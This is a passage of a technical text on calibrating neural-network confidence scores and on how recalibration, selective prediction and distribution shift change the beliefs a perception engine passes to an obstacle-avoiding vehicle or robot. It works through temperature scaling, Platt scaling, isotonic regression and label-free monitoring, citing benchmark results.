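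The test for a correct detection should also match the belief. D-ECE counts a box with an IoU of 0.48 as an error, although the belief `obstacle` would be true if the box covers half of a real car. Kuzucu and colleagues propose a measure under which a box's ideal score is its expected IoU. That suits a planner that needs exact positions. But a detector calibrated this way would give a score of only 0.6 to a box that certainly contains an obstacle but fits it loosely, and an engine with a threshold of 0.9 for the belief `obstacle` would discard the box.

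D-ECE concerns false alarms, but the safety of the stopping vehicle depends on missed obstacles, which an engineer has to count using labelled images. The detector will have drawn boxes around some of these obstacles but scored them below the threshold, and a lower threshold or different scores could recover them. Neither change can recover an obstacle if the detector drew no box for it.

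## How does recalibration change which beliefs are asserted?

An engineer can recalibrate an overconfident network without retraining it by passing its outputs through a small function fitted on labelled images held out of training. This changes the confidence values that the abstraction engine compares with its thresholds, so the same images can give the agent different beliefs.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

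Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The engineer chooses the $T$ that minimises average cross-entropy on the held-out images. Suppose a yes/no network favours its answer by 3 logits on every held-out image, a confidence of 0.953, but is right on only 82% of them. The loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.82, which requires $3/T = \ln(0.82/0.18)$, so $T$ is about 2.

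Finding $T$ is still easy with real logits, which vary from image to image. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the loss has a single minimum as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out image. Otherwise, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and every confidence goes to 1. Even a network with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of classifying 100 images without a mistake, and an engine that used the resulting temperature would never return "unknown". Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting $T$ fall below 1, which avoids the problem but also prevents any correction to an underconfident network.

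Platt scaling, designed for yes/no scores, fits two numbers:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Here $a$ multiplies the logit, as $1/T$ does in temperature scaling, and $b$ moves all the scores up or down together. The shift matters when obstacles are rare, because a temperature above 1 pulls every yes/no score towards 0.5. Suppose 10 images in 100 have an obstacle logit of 3 and the other 90 have a logit of −4. The average obstacle score is 11% at $T = 1$ and 19% at $T = 2$. Mattei and Loureiro warn that changing the temperature can affect average class proportions in unexpected ways. Platt scaling avoids this on the held-out images, because fitting $b$ makes the average score equal the share of images that show an obstacle.

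Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the raw score rises, with the smallest squared error. Suppose six images have obstacle scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and all but those at 0.2 and 0.5 show an obstacle. Because the image at 0.4 shows an obstacle and the one at 0.5 doesn't, the method gives both the average of their labels, 0.5. The image at 0.2 gets 0, and the top three get 1. With so few images, the values of 0 and 1 are far too extreme, and no threshold on the recalibrated scores can separate a raw score of 0.7 from one of 0.9.

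Guo and colleagues compared these methods in 2017. The table shows some of their results as ECE in percent. Matrix scaling, in the last column, multiplies the list of logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant to each entry of the result. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling.

| Task and network | Before | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
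| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.77 | Did not converge |
| Positive or negative film reviews, TreeLSTM | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Reuters news topics, DAN | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

On the image tasks, temperature scaling corrected most of the calibration error with a single parameter. Matrix scaling made calibration worse on CIFAR-100 because it has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 images to fit them. Their Reuters network was already well calibrated, and most of the methods they tried made its calibration slightly worse. Matrix scaling can also change which class ranks first, as can isotonic regression, which Guo and colleagues fitted to each class separately. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only adjustment linear in the logits that never changes the top class.

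*CHAIN* (2026) compares six recalibration methods on yes/no forecasts by language models. Temperature scaling scored best on all four measures, averaged over 24 combinations of model and dataset. Platt scaling can match any temperature by setting its extra parameter $b$ to zero, so its poorer result on new data suggests that $b$ fitted noise.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports much larger corrections for four language models that moderate online content. The fitted temperatures ranged from 5.7 to 8.1, and the ECE fell from 12.5–19.8% to 3.5–5.1%. Each temperature varied little across 20 random splits of the data.

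Recalibration can also change which network appears best calibrated. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) compares networks trained with cross-entropy to networks trained with evidential deep learning, which aims to make a network estimate its own uncertainty. On one dataset, the evidential networks had lower ECE before recalibration (5.1% to 6.0%, against 7.7% to 8.5%) but higher ECE after each network was given its own temperature (3.9% to 4.4%, against 2.5% to 3.1%). An engineer who plans to recalibrate should therefore compare networks after recalibration.

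### With two classes, only the threshold moves

For a yes/no score, dividing the logit by $T$ takes the $T$-th root of the odds. A recalibrated score therefore reaches the threshold $t$ exactly when the raw odds reach $\left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^T$. For example, a threshold of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so with $T = 2$ the raw odds must reach 81 to 1, a score of about 0.988. Recalibrating and keeping the threshold at 0.9 gives the agent the same beliefs as leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to about 0.988.

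| Temperature | Raw score equivalent to 0.9 | Raw score equivalent to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.0014 |
| 5.7 | 0.999996 | 0.000004 |

An obstacle with a logit of 3 has a raw score of 0.953, so the engine asserts `obstacle`. At $T = 2$ its score is 0.818, and the outcome is "unknown". If the vehicle's plan has the guard `~B obstacle`, it now drives into an obstacle it would have stopped for before, even though its scores are more accurate. If it has a separate plan for the unknown case, it slows down and looks again.

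A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reports that a temperature near 0.5 improves the ECE of CLIP, used without further training, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a yes/no score, a temperature of 0.5 would raise a raw 0.818 to 0.953, which would change an "unknown" into a belief.

Recalibrating lets the engineer use cut-offs derived from costs directly, instead of moving each threshold to compensate for miscalibration. The earlier costs for a missed obstacle, a false alarm and a second look gave cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.001. If the network's logits are twice as large as they should be, the equivalent cut-offs on its raw confidence are 0.988 and about one in a million. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lets the engineer use 0.9 and 0.001 unchanged.

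A threshold chosen by counting errors already allows for overconfidence, so adding a temperature afterwards corrects for it twice. If SGR has set a threshold of 0.988 on the raw scores, and a colleague later adds a temperature of 2 without changing the threshold, the engine then requires a raw score of 0.99985 and stops asserting many true beliefs.

Rounding can also prevent recalibration. An engineer who has only the softmax values can raise each to the power $1/T$ and divide the results by their sum, which Mattei and Loureiro show is equivalent to dividing the logits by $T$. This works only with the scores of all the classes. If the engine receives just the top score in a 16-bit number format, 0.999996 rounds to exactly 1, and no temperature can lower it. With temperatures like those in *Safety-Flag*, the engine therefore needs either the logits or every class's score.

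### With more classes, the order can change

With three or more classes, the effect of recalibration depends on the cutting rule. The earlier image has logits of 3.4 for "obstacle", 1.4 for "clear floor" and 0.2 for "shadow". Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 changes its scores from 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03 to 0.64, 0.23 and 0.13.

| Rule | Before | At $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top class | `obstacle` | `obstacle` |
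| Threshold of 0.8 | `obstacle` | Nothing |
| Denial at 0.1 or below | Denial of "shadow" | Nothing |
| Margin of 0.5 | `obstacle` | Nothing |
| "None of these" class, logit 2.0 | `obstacle` | `obstacle` |

Recalibration does not affect the two rules that only compare classes. For the others, the direction of the change follows from Mattei and Loureiro's results. Raising $T$ always spreads an image's scores more evenly, so the highest score falls and the lowest rises. A temperature above 1 can therefore remove beliefs from an engine with a fixed threshold above 0.5, but can never add one.

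How far the highest score falls differs between images, and this can change their order. Suppose image A has logits (6, 0, 0) and image B has (5, 0, −40):

| | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.995 | 0.909 |
| Image B | 0.993 | 0.924 |

A threshold of 0.994 on the raw scores accepts only A, while a threshold of 0.92 after recalibration accepts only B. No single raw threshold accepts B without A, so recalibration is no longer equivalent to moving the threshold.

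The reason is the number of rival classes. Rabanser and Papernot write the confidence as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

where $d_j$ is how far class $j$'s logit lies below the top one. Image A has two rivals 6 below the top, which contribute $2e^{-6/T}$. Image B has one rival 5 below, which contributes $e^{-5/T}$, and another so far below that it hardly counts. The two sums are equal when $T = 1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44, and above that temperature B ranks higher.

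Many weak rivals make the effect much larger. If an image's top logit is 12 and the other 999 classes each have a logit of 0, its confidence is 0.994 at $T = 1$ and 0.29 at $T = 2$. Image B, which starts from almost the same confidence, falls only to 0.924. A temperature fitted for a network with 1,000 classes can therefore affect some beliefs much more than others.

### Does recalibration help the engine know when to abstain?

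An engine that returns "unknown" for doubtful images works well if wrong predictions score lower than right ones, whatever the exact scores are. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve this ranking. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this for language models that answer yes/no questions about causes. Changing the temperature altered their ECE but left the AUROC nearly constant. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

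With more than two classes, recalibration can change how inputs rank by confidence, and researchers disagree about whether this helps. Rabanser and Papernot measure how much accuracy is lost relative to a perfect ranking at each level of coverage, the share of inputs accepted. For example, if a network is right on 80% of images, a perfect ranking would let the engine accept 80% of them with 100% accuracy. If the engine's accuracy on the 80% it accepts is only 92%, the gap is 8 percentage points.

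They prove that the gap is at most the sum of three terms, which account for inherently ambiguous images, the network's distance from the best possible classifier, and ranking error (the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong images). A gap measured on real data also reflects sampling error, imperfect training and changed conditions. Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence scores accepts the same images at the same coverage, so it does not change the gap.

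*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser's doctoral thesis, gives results for a dataset of 196 kinds of car. The gap here is averaged over all levels of coverage, and the last column shows an ensemble of five networks for comparison.

| Network | ECE before | ECE after | Gap before | Gap after | Ensemble's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.159 |
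| ResNet-18 | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

Temperature scaling removed over three quarters of the small network's calibration error but left its gap almost unchanged. These measurements are better evidence than the accompanying theoretical argument. Images A and B stay swapped at every temperature above 1.44, so a fitted temperature of 2 reorders them, along with every other pair whose swapping point lies between 1 and 2. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps must be rare because two images swap places only at isolated temperatures, but this doesn't establish how many pairs a fitted temperature reorders. Only an experiment can show that, and whether the new order is better.

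Rabanser and Papernot recommend a small extra network for predicting a classifier's errors. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence ranking can still improve. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than the confidence of both the plain network and the temperature-scaled one, but barely better than that of an ensemble.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors. They measure error detection by AUROC, the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 90.8% with ordinary training, 86.9% with mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and 81.9% with label smoothing. Mixup lowered AUROC even though it reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0%. Label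 smoothing lowered the confidence of correct predictions, so it overlapped more with the confidence of wrong ones.

Mixup and label smoothing change the training, so they produce a different network with a different ranking. An engineer who recalibrates a finished network doesn't face this problem, so the more relevant result is for temperature scaling. It slightly worsened error detection when Zhu and colleagues fitted $T$ in the usual way, and the improvement was negligible even when they chose the best $T$ on the test images themselves. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a later paper, repeats the general conclusion.

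*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues, in reply to Zhu and colleagues, that calibration can help detect errors in certain tasks with the right technique. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv tested temperature scaling on 523 ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), fitting each temperature on 5,000 images and evaluating on another 45,000. It improved the AUROC of some classifiers, mostly those with a fitted temperature below 1, but their ECE did not necessarily improve as well.

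Low temperatures might help when a network's errors are mostly confusions between two similar classes. As $T$ falls, the second-highest logit dominates the sum in the confidence formula, so the ranking depends more on the gap between the top two logits and less on the distant classes. For such a network, that gap may predict errors better than a confidence that gives the distant classes more weight. In the experiments, however, temperature scaling changes a trained network's ranking only slightly, for better or worse. For an engineer who wants fewer "unknown" outcomes at the same error rate, an ensemble is a better first option.

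### Calibration on the accepted images

Another group of methods also lets the system abstain, but for a different purpose. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, train a second network, the selector, to reject images whose confidence is unreliable. Their aim is selective calibration. If $f(x)$ is the score for "yes" and $g(x) = 1$ means that the selector accepts the image, they require

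$$P(y = 1 \mid f(x) = q,\ g(x) = 1) = q$$

for every score $q$ among the accepted images. They use the example of a scan from a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor needs to know about the 30%. Their system should keep this scan if the 30% is trustworthy, whereas a system that ranks by confidence would reject it early.

Fisch and colleagues trained the selector on altered copies of the training data to prepare it for new conditions. They tested it on several image-classification tasks and on predicting lung cancer risk. Its calibration error, averaged over levels of coverage, was 18% to 25% lower than that of methods that select by confidence.

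Fisch and colleagues do not change the scores. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) train the selector and the recalibration function together in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*. A single temperature often can't suit all images. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.95 on both daytime and night-time images, but is right on 95% of the daytime images and 75% of the night-time ones. If there are equally many of each, a single temperature that lowers the confidence to the average accuracy of 0.85 leaves it wrong by 10 points on both. If the selector rejects the night-time images instead, the original scores are correct for the rest.

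The method works in four steps:

1. The selector reads the classifier's internal features and gives each image a weight between 0 and 1.
2. A temperature or Platt function adjusts the confidence.
3. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the adjusted confidence and whether the prediction was right, counting each image by its weight. A penalty keeps the average weight near the chosen coverage.
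4. In use, the system accepts images whose weight is above a threshold, which the engineer sets on unlabelled images to reach that coverage.

In tests on medical images and on classifiers used without task-specific training, combining selection with recalibration gave lower calibration error than either alone. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce accuracy. For example, if a network has a confidence of 0.7 on two groups of images but is right on 99% of one and 70% of the other, the method may reject the first group, because 0.7 understates its accuracy, and keep the second, which has far more errors.

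So these results don't contradict those of Rabanser and Papernot or Zhu and colleagues, who measure something else.

| Work | What it measures | What an engineer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and Papernot | Accuracy on accepted images, compared with a perfect ranking | How many beliefs the engine can assert at a given error rate |
| Zhu and colleagues | How well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones | Whether a threshold will catch errors |
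| Fisch and colleagues; Zollo and colleagues | Calibration error on accepted images | Whether an accepted score of 0.9 means 90% |

An engine that sends the agent facts without their scores mostly needs those scores to rank images well. Selective calibration helps if the engineer derives the cut-offs from costs, because that calculation treats the score as a probability. The engine then needs one test to accept an image and another to decide whether its score supports a belief. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, if an accepted image has a reliable obstacle score of 0.55, the engine tells the agent neither that there is an obstacle nor that there isn't.

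### Measuring the beliefs again

In *Integrating Deep RL and Bayesian Inference for ObjectNav in Mobile Robotics*, Castelo-Branco, Santos-Victor and Bernardino (2026) combine a temperature and a threshold in a robot that searches for household objects. They replace the separate yes/no scores of its detector, YOLO11, with a softmax and fit a temperature on the everyday photographs of COCO. In a simulated office and apartment, the search ends when the robot detects its target with a confidence above 0.8. If the confidence is too low, the robot can move closer and look again.

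The raw score needed to reach the 0.8 threshold depends on the temperature. Against a single rival class, it is 0.89 at $T = 1.5$ and 0.94 at $T = 2$. Refitting the temperature on other images would therefore change when the robot stops searching, even if the threshold stayed at 0.8. COCO photographs also differ from simulated rooms, so a temperature that suits one may not suit the other.

Rules that combine frames need checking too. In the earlier hysteresis example, the engine added `obstacle` because the first frame scored 0.93, the highest of the six. If these are yes/no scores, a temperature of 2 lowers 0.93 to 0.785, and the engine never adds the belief.

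The proof about the agent still holds after recalibration because the model checker has already tried every combination of beliefs, but any calculation that uses the frequency of wrong or missing beliefs no longer holds. Suppose an engineer tests a yes/no network on 1,000 images with an obstacle and 1,000 without, using thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1, then repeats the test at a temperature of 2. The counts below are illustrative.

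| True scene | Belief sent to the agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | `obstacle` | 880 | 790 |
| Obstacle | Neither | 100 | 205 |
| Obstacle | `no_obstacle` | 20 | 5 |
| Clear | `obstacle` | 20 | 5 |
| Clear | Neither | 80 | 215 |
| Clear | `no_obstacle` | 900 | 780 |

Recalibration cuts false beliefs of both kinds by three quarters. A vehicle that drives on only if it believes `no_obstacle` now drives at 5 obstacles in 1,000 instead of 20, but it slows down for 215 clear scenes instead of 80. A vehicle with the guard `~B obstacle` drives on whenever it doesn't believe there is an obstacle, so it now drives at 210 obstacles instead of 120. Because the same temperature makes the first program safer and the second more dangerous, a safety calculation needs the frequency of "unknown" as well as the error rates. It should also allow for sampling error, since the 95% upper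 confidence bound for five errors in 1,000 images is about 1%, compared with the observed rate of 0.5%.

The engineer should first fit the temperature, then set the threshold on the recalibrated scores, and finally measure the error rates on images used in neither step. With two classes, the same images can be used to fit the temperature and run SGR, because the temperature doesn't affect how SGR sorts them. With more classes, the temperature can change the sorting, so SGR's guarantee requires separate images.

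## What happens to the beliefs when conditions differ from the training data?

Error counts from test images predict errors in an agent's beliefs only while the camera's images remain similar to the test images. Under distribution shift, the counts can change even if the network, temperature and threshold stay the same.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose engineers trained the vehicle's obstacle classifier on images from a clean, well-lit warehouse. If dust settles on the lens, the same objects look different, which is called covariate shift. If staff start clearing the aisles every hour, obstacles look the same but become rarer, which is called label shift. If someone leaves a sheet of glass in an aisle, the camera records a kind of object that was never in the training images.

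Label shift alone can make many beliefs false. Take the earlier illustrative engine before recalibration. It asserted `obstacle` for 88% of images with an obstacle and 2% of clear ones, and `no_obstacle` for 2% and 90%. If a share $\pi$ of images shows an obstacle, the share of `obstacle` beliefs that are true is

$$\frac{0.88\,\pi}{0.88\,\pi + 0.02\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Images with an obstacle | `obstacle` beliefs that are true | `no_obstacle` beliefs that are true |
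|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 99.75% |
| 1% | 30.8% | 99.98% |

If obstacles fall from 10% to 1% of images, more than two thirds of the agent's obstacle beliefs are false, even though the network processes each image exactly as before. A rise from 10% to 50% is more dangerous because the share of "no obstacle" beliefs that are false increases from about one in 400 to one in 46.

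Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, note that under pure label shift the scores within each true class keep the same distribution. Separate error limits for each class, such as Rava and Gang's, therefore still hold. But the scores are no longer accurate as probabilities, because the true odds of an obstacle at a given score change by the same factor as the overall odds of meeting one. A score of 0.9 that was calibrated on equal numbers of both classes means a probability of only 0.5 when 10% of images show an obstacle.

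In practice, several conditions often change at once. In two of the medical datasets used in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the scanner, the patients and the frequency of disease all changed together.

### The 2019 benchmark

The standard reference on calibration under shift is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained and recalibrated networks on ordinary data, then tested them on increasingly altered versions. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, used newsgroup posts on new topics, and randomly replaced entries in advertising-click records.

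The study compared plain softmax scores, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, dropout (which averages many runs with random parts of the network switched off) and several approximate Bayesian methods. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew stronger. The table shows the ECE across the distorted versions of each photo collection. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

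| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still beat plain softmax on the photographs, but much of the calibration error it had removed came back as the distortion grew. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy only for those images. If distortion then lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% but average confidence only from 0.9 to 0.8, the fixed temperature leaves a gap of 0.2. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

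Ensembles did best overall, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. When Ovadia and colleagues gave their digit classifiers images of letters, most methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence. Recalibration can't make such a score correct, because none of the available classes is the right answer.

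### Newer networks

The three recent networks that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident on ImageNet became better calibrated on ImageNet-V2, a later set of images collected in the same way. Their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of three older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which at first brings an underconfident network's confidence closer to its accuracy.

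A lower ECE can come with more false beliefs. If predictions with a score near 0.9 are right 97% of the time on clean images and 90% of the time on distorted ones, the calibration error at that score disappears, but the share of false beliefs rises from 3% to 10%. Recalibrating on clean images also removes the safety margin that underconfidence provided. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the recent networks, by 3.4 points at the strongest distortion. The favourable pattern may also depend on pretraining with similar images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions, ECE again rose with the error rate.

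*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, each with a small classifier on top, on four collections of aerial and satellite images. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% under a medium level of simulated cloud and 15% at the heaviest level, where cloud covered the whole image. A calibrated network would have become much less confident as its accuracy fell, but nearly all of these became overconfident. Among the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) under medium cloud was 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after it.

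These encoders were close to calibrated on clean images, with an average ECE below 4%, so they had no initial underconfidence to offset overconfidence under the simulated clouds. That may explain why the results differ from those on ImageNet, although the severity of the clouds may also have contributed.

A confidence threshold gave little protection on distorted images. On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest, but the gain shrank to zero as the distortion grew. Averaged over the distortions, about 10% of images had a wrong prediction with confidence above 0.9, even counting only images whose internal features had moved more than the median amount. An engine with a threshold of 0.9 would turn all of these predictions into false beliefs. Picking the encoder with the lowest ECE on clean images would not have avoided the problem, because the encoders' ranking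 on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under medium cloud.

Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural shifts in images, such as those caused by new hospital scanners or new wildlife camera locations, instead of simulated ones. They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of the fine-tuned classifiers were best. For single networks, adding about one unrelated texture picture for every ten images used in recalibration improved calibration under shift. However, it often worsened calibration on familiar images, and in ensembles it often worsened calibration under shift too. An engineer with an ensemble should recalibrate each network before averaging and leave the textures out.

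### From a simulated arena to a real one

Two networks on the same robot can fail in quite different ways. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, workshop paper, August 2026) studied the perception software of a search-and-rescue robot. The study used 1,240 images of a disaster-training arena, made up of 505 computer renderings and 735 photographs of the physical arena. The test sets contained 52 renderings and 72 photographs.

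One network classifies small square image patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. Its accuracy was 60.4% on simulated patches and 58.1% on real ones, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.385 to 0.403. Because the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 0.98 on the real patches. At least 84% of those patches must have scored 0.9 or more. Even if the network misclassified every lower-scoring patch, at least 30% of the beliefs accepted at a threshold of 0.9 would be false.

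The error was already large in simulation, and the move to real images may not have increased it. Argüello Ron and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the measured increase by recalculating it on random resamples of the test data. Resampling individual patches gave a 95% interval from +0.005 to +0.032, which excludes zero. But patches from one photograph share its lighting and surfaces, so they are not independent. Resampling whole images gave an interval from −0.022 to +0.059, which includes zero. The test data contain too few images to establish that the error grew.

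The other network, a version of YOLOv8, labels pixels with one of nine classes. Its ECE fell from 0.448 in simulation to 0.035 on the photographs, and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%. Both measures cover only the pixels it labelled, and the share of pixels it labelled fell from 6.0% to 1.0%. An engineer who looked only at accuracy and ECE would miss this drop and conclude that the network works better in the real arena. The threshold was already 0.001, so lowering it further could hardly have brought the labels back.

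Most of the sixfold drop came from S100, a class specific to rescue tests, which shrank from 5.2% of all pixels to 0.5%. Labels for the terrain classes grass, gravel and wood together fell by only about half, from 0.73% to 0.37%. The network labelled no pixel of the real test images as gravel, so an agent that waited for a belief about gravel would have fared worst.

Argüello Ron and colleagues then fitted three recalibration methods on simulated images and applied them unchanged to the photographs:

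| Method | Terrain classifier, ECE on photographs | Pixel labeller, ECE on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.067 | 0.642 |
| Platt scaling | 0.073 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.071 | 0.248 |

Isotonic regression removed 82% of the terrain classifier's calibration error, and the other two methods did about as well. All three transferred because this network was overconfident by nearly the same amount in both settings. The pixel labeller was wrong on almost half of its scored pixels in simulation, so its fitted temperature was very high, about 19. On the photographs, that temperature lowered the average confidence to about 0.34 for labels that were 98.5% correct, and the ECE rose eighteenfold. A threshold of 0.9 would discard most of these correct labels.

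Conformal prediction, also tested on the terrain classifier, returns a set of classes chosen to contain the true one with a given probability, for example 90%. The standard version always returned all five of the network's output classes (the four terrains and a background class), which gave the agent no information. The network puts nearly its whole score on one class even when it is wrong, so a cut-off loose enough to include the true class in those cases also includes every other class. Another version, which loosens the cut-off after each error and tightens it after each success, produced sets that contained the true class 90.7% of the time and averaged 3.5 classes. It needs to know the true class after each prediction, which a robot in a collapsed building usually doesn't.

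### False beliefs and missing beliefs

Conditions that differ from the training data can cause two separate failures in an agent's beliefs. The network may stay confident while making more errors, so more wrong classifications pass the unchanged threshold and become false beliefs. Scores may also fall below the threshold, or detections may disappear, so that the agent stops receiving beliefs. An agent whose guards use negation as failure then treats the missing beliefs as meaning that nothing is there.

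As with recalibration, the effect depends on the guard. These illustrative counts are for 1,000 images of obstacles, seen through a clean lens and through a dusty one that causes one failure or the other:

| | Clean lens | Dust causes false denials | Dust causes missing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine asserts `obstacle` | 880 | 600 | 200 |
| Engine asserts neither | 100 | 100 | 780 |
| Engine asserts `no_obstacle` | 20 | 300 | 20 |
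| Drives on with guard `~B obstacle` | 120 | 400 | 800 |
| Drives on with guard `B no_obstacle` | 20 | 300 | 20 |

Requiring the vehicle to believe that the floor is clear protects it from the extra missing beliefs but not from the extra false denials. Combining several frames helps little with either problem, because the dust stays on the lens.

### What a monitor can detect without labels

The engine can record how often it asserts each belief, how often it asserts nothing and how the scores are distributed, even though a running vehicle has no ground-truth labels to show which beliefs are false. It can also compare image statistics, such as brightness and sharpness, with those of the training images. In the rescue robot, logging the share of labelled pixels would have shown the drop from 6.0% to 1.0%.

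What such a log cannot always do is identify the cause. Suppose half of the images normally show an obstacle, and the share of `obstacle` beliefs suddenly falls from 45% to 10.6%. At least three explanations fit:

| Engine's output | Normal | Obstacles now in 10% of images | Dust, most obstacles denied | Dust, most obstacles missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `obstacle` | 45.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
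| Neither | 9.0% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 43.4% |
| `no_obstacle` | 46.0% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 46.0% |

The jump in "neither" shows that beliefs are missing. But the rates are exactly the same whether staff have cleared the aisles, which is harmless, or a dusty lens makes the engine record 72% of obstacles as absent. Only other evidence, such as image sharpness or a few labels, can distinguish the two cases.

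Han and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Labelled data from the old conditions and any amount of unlabelled data from the new ones can be consistent with two situations that need different thresholds. A rule that is safe in both must return larger sets of possible classes than necessary in one of them. An engine using such a rule would produce more "unknown" outcomes.

Sometimes the correct label changes while the inputs stay the same. If the vehicle is fitted with smaller wheels, a cable on the floor that used to be harmless becomes an obstacle, although its image is the same as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that no monitor without labels can detect such a change, because if the inputs behave as before, so does any statistic computed from them. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated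 a mental-health classifier that got worse while tests on its inputs raised no alarm. A monitor with immediate access to the true outcomes reacted soon after the decline began. When the outcomes arrived after realistic delays of months to years, the monitor never reacted before the simulation ended.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that methods for estimating accuracy without labels depend on assumptions about how conditions have changed. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests for a loss of accuracy using labels only from the original conditions, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models as the warning sign. For radar detectors, the better method in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026)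 usually estimated the error rate to within 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to detect a rise from 2% to 30%, but not to check a limit of 0.1%. The method uses the class frequencies in the training data as its reference, so its estimates could be wrong if the real frequencies change.

Confidence alone is a poor signal that conditions differ from the training data. Lehmann and colleagues could not detect the shift from confidence in their experiments and suggest using the network's internal features instead. Whatever signal the monitor uses, the engine can report an alarm as another belief, such as `perception_degraded`, for which the agent has a plan to slow down or stop.

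### Recalibrating in use

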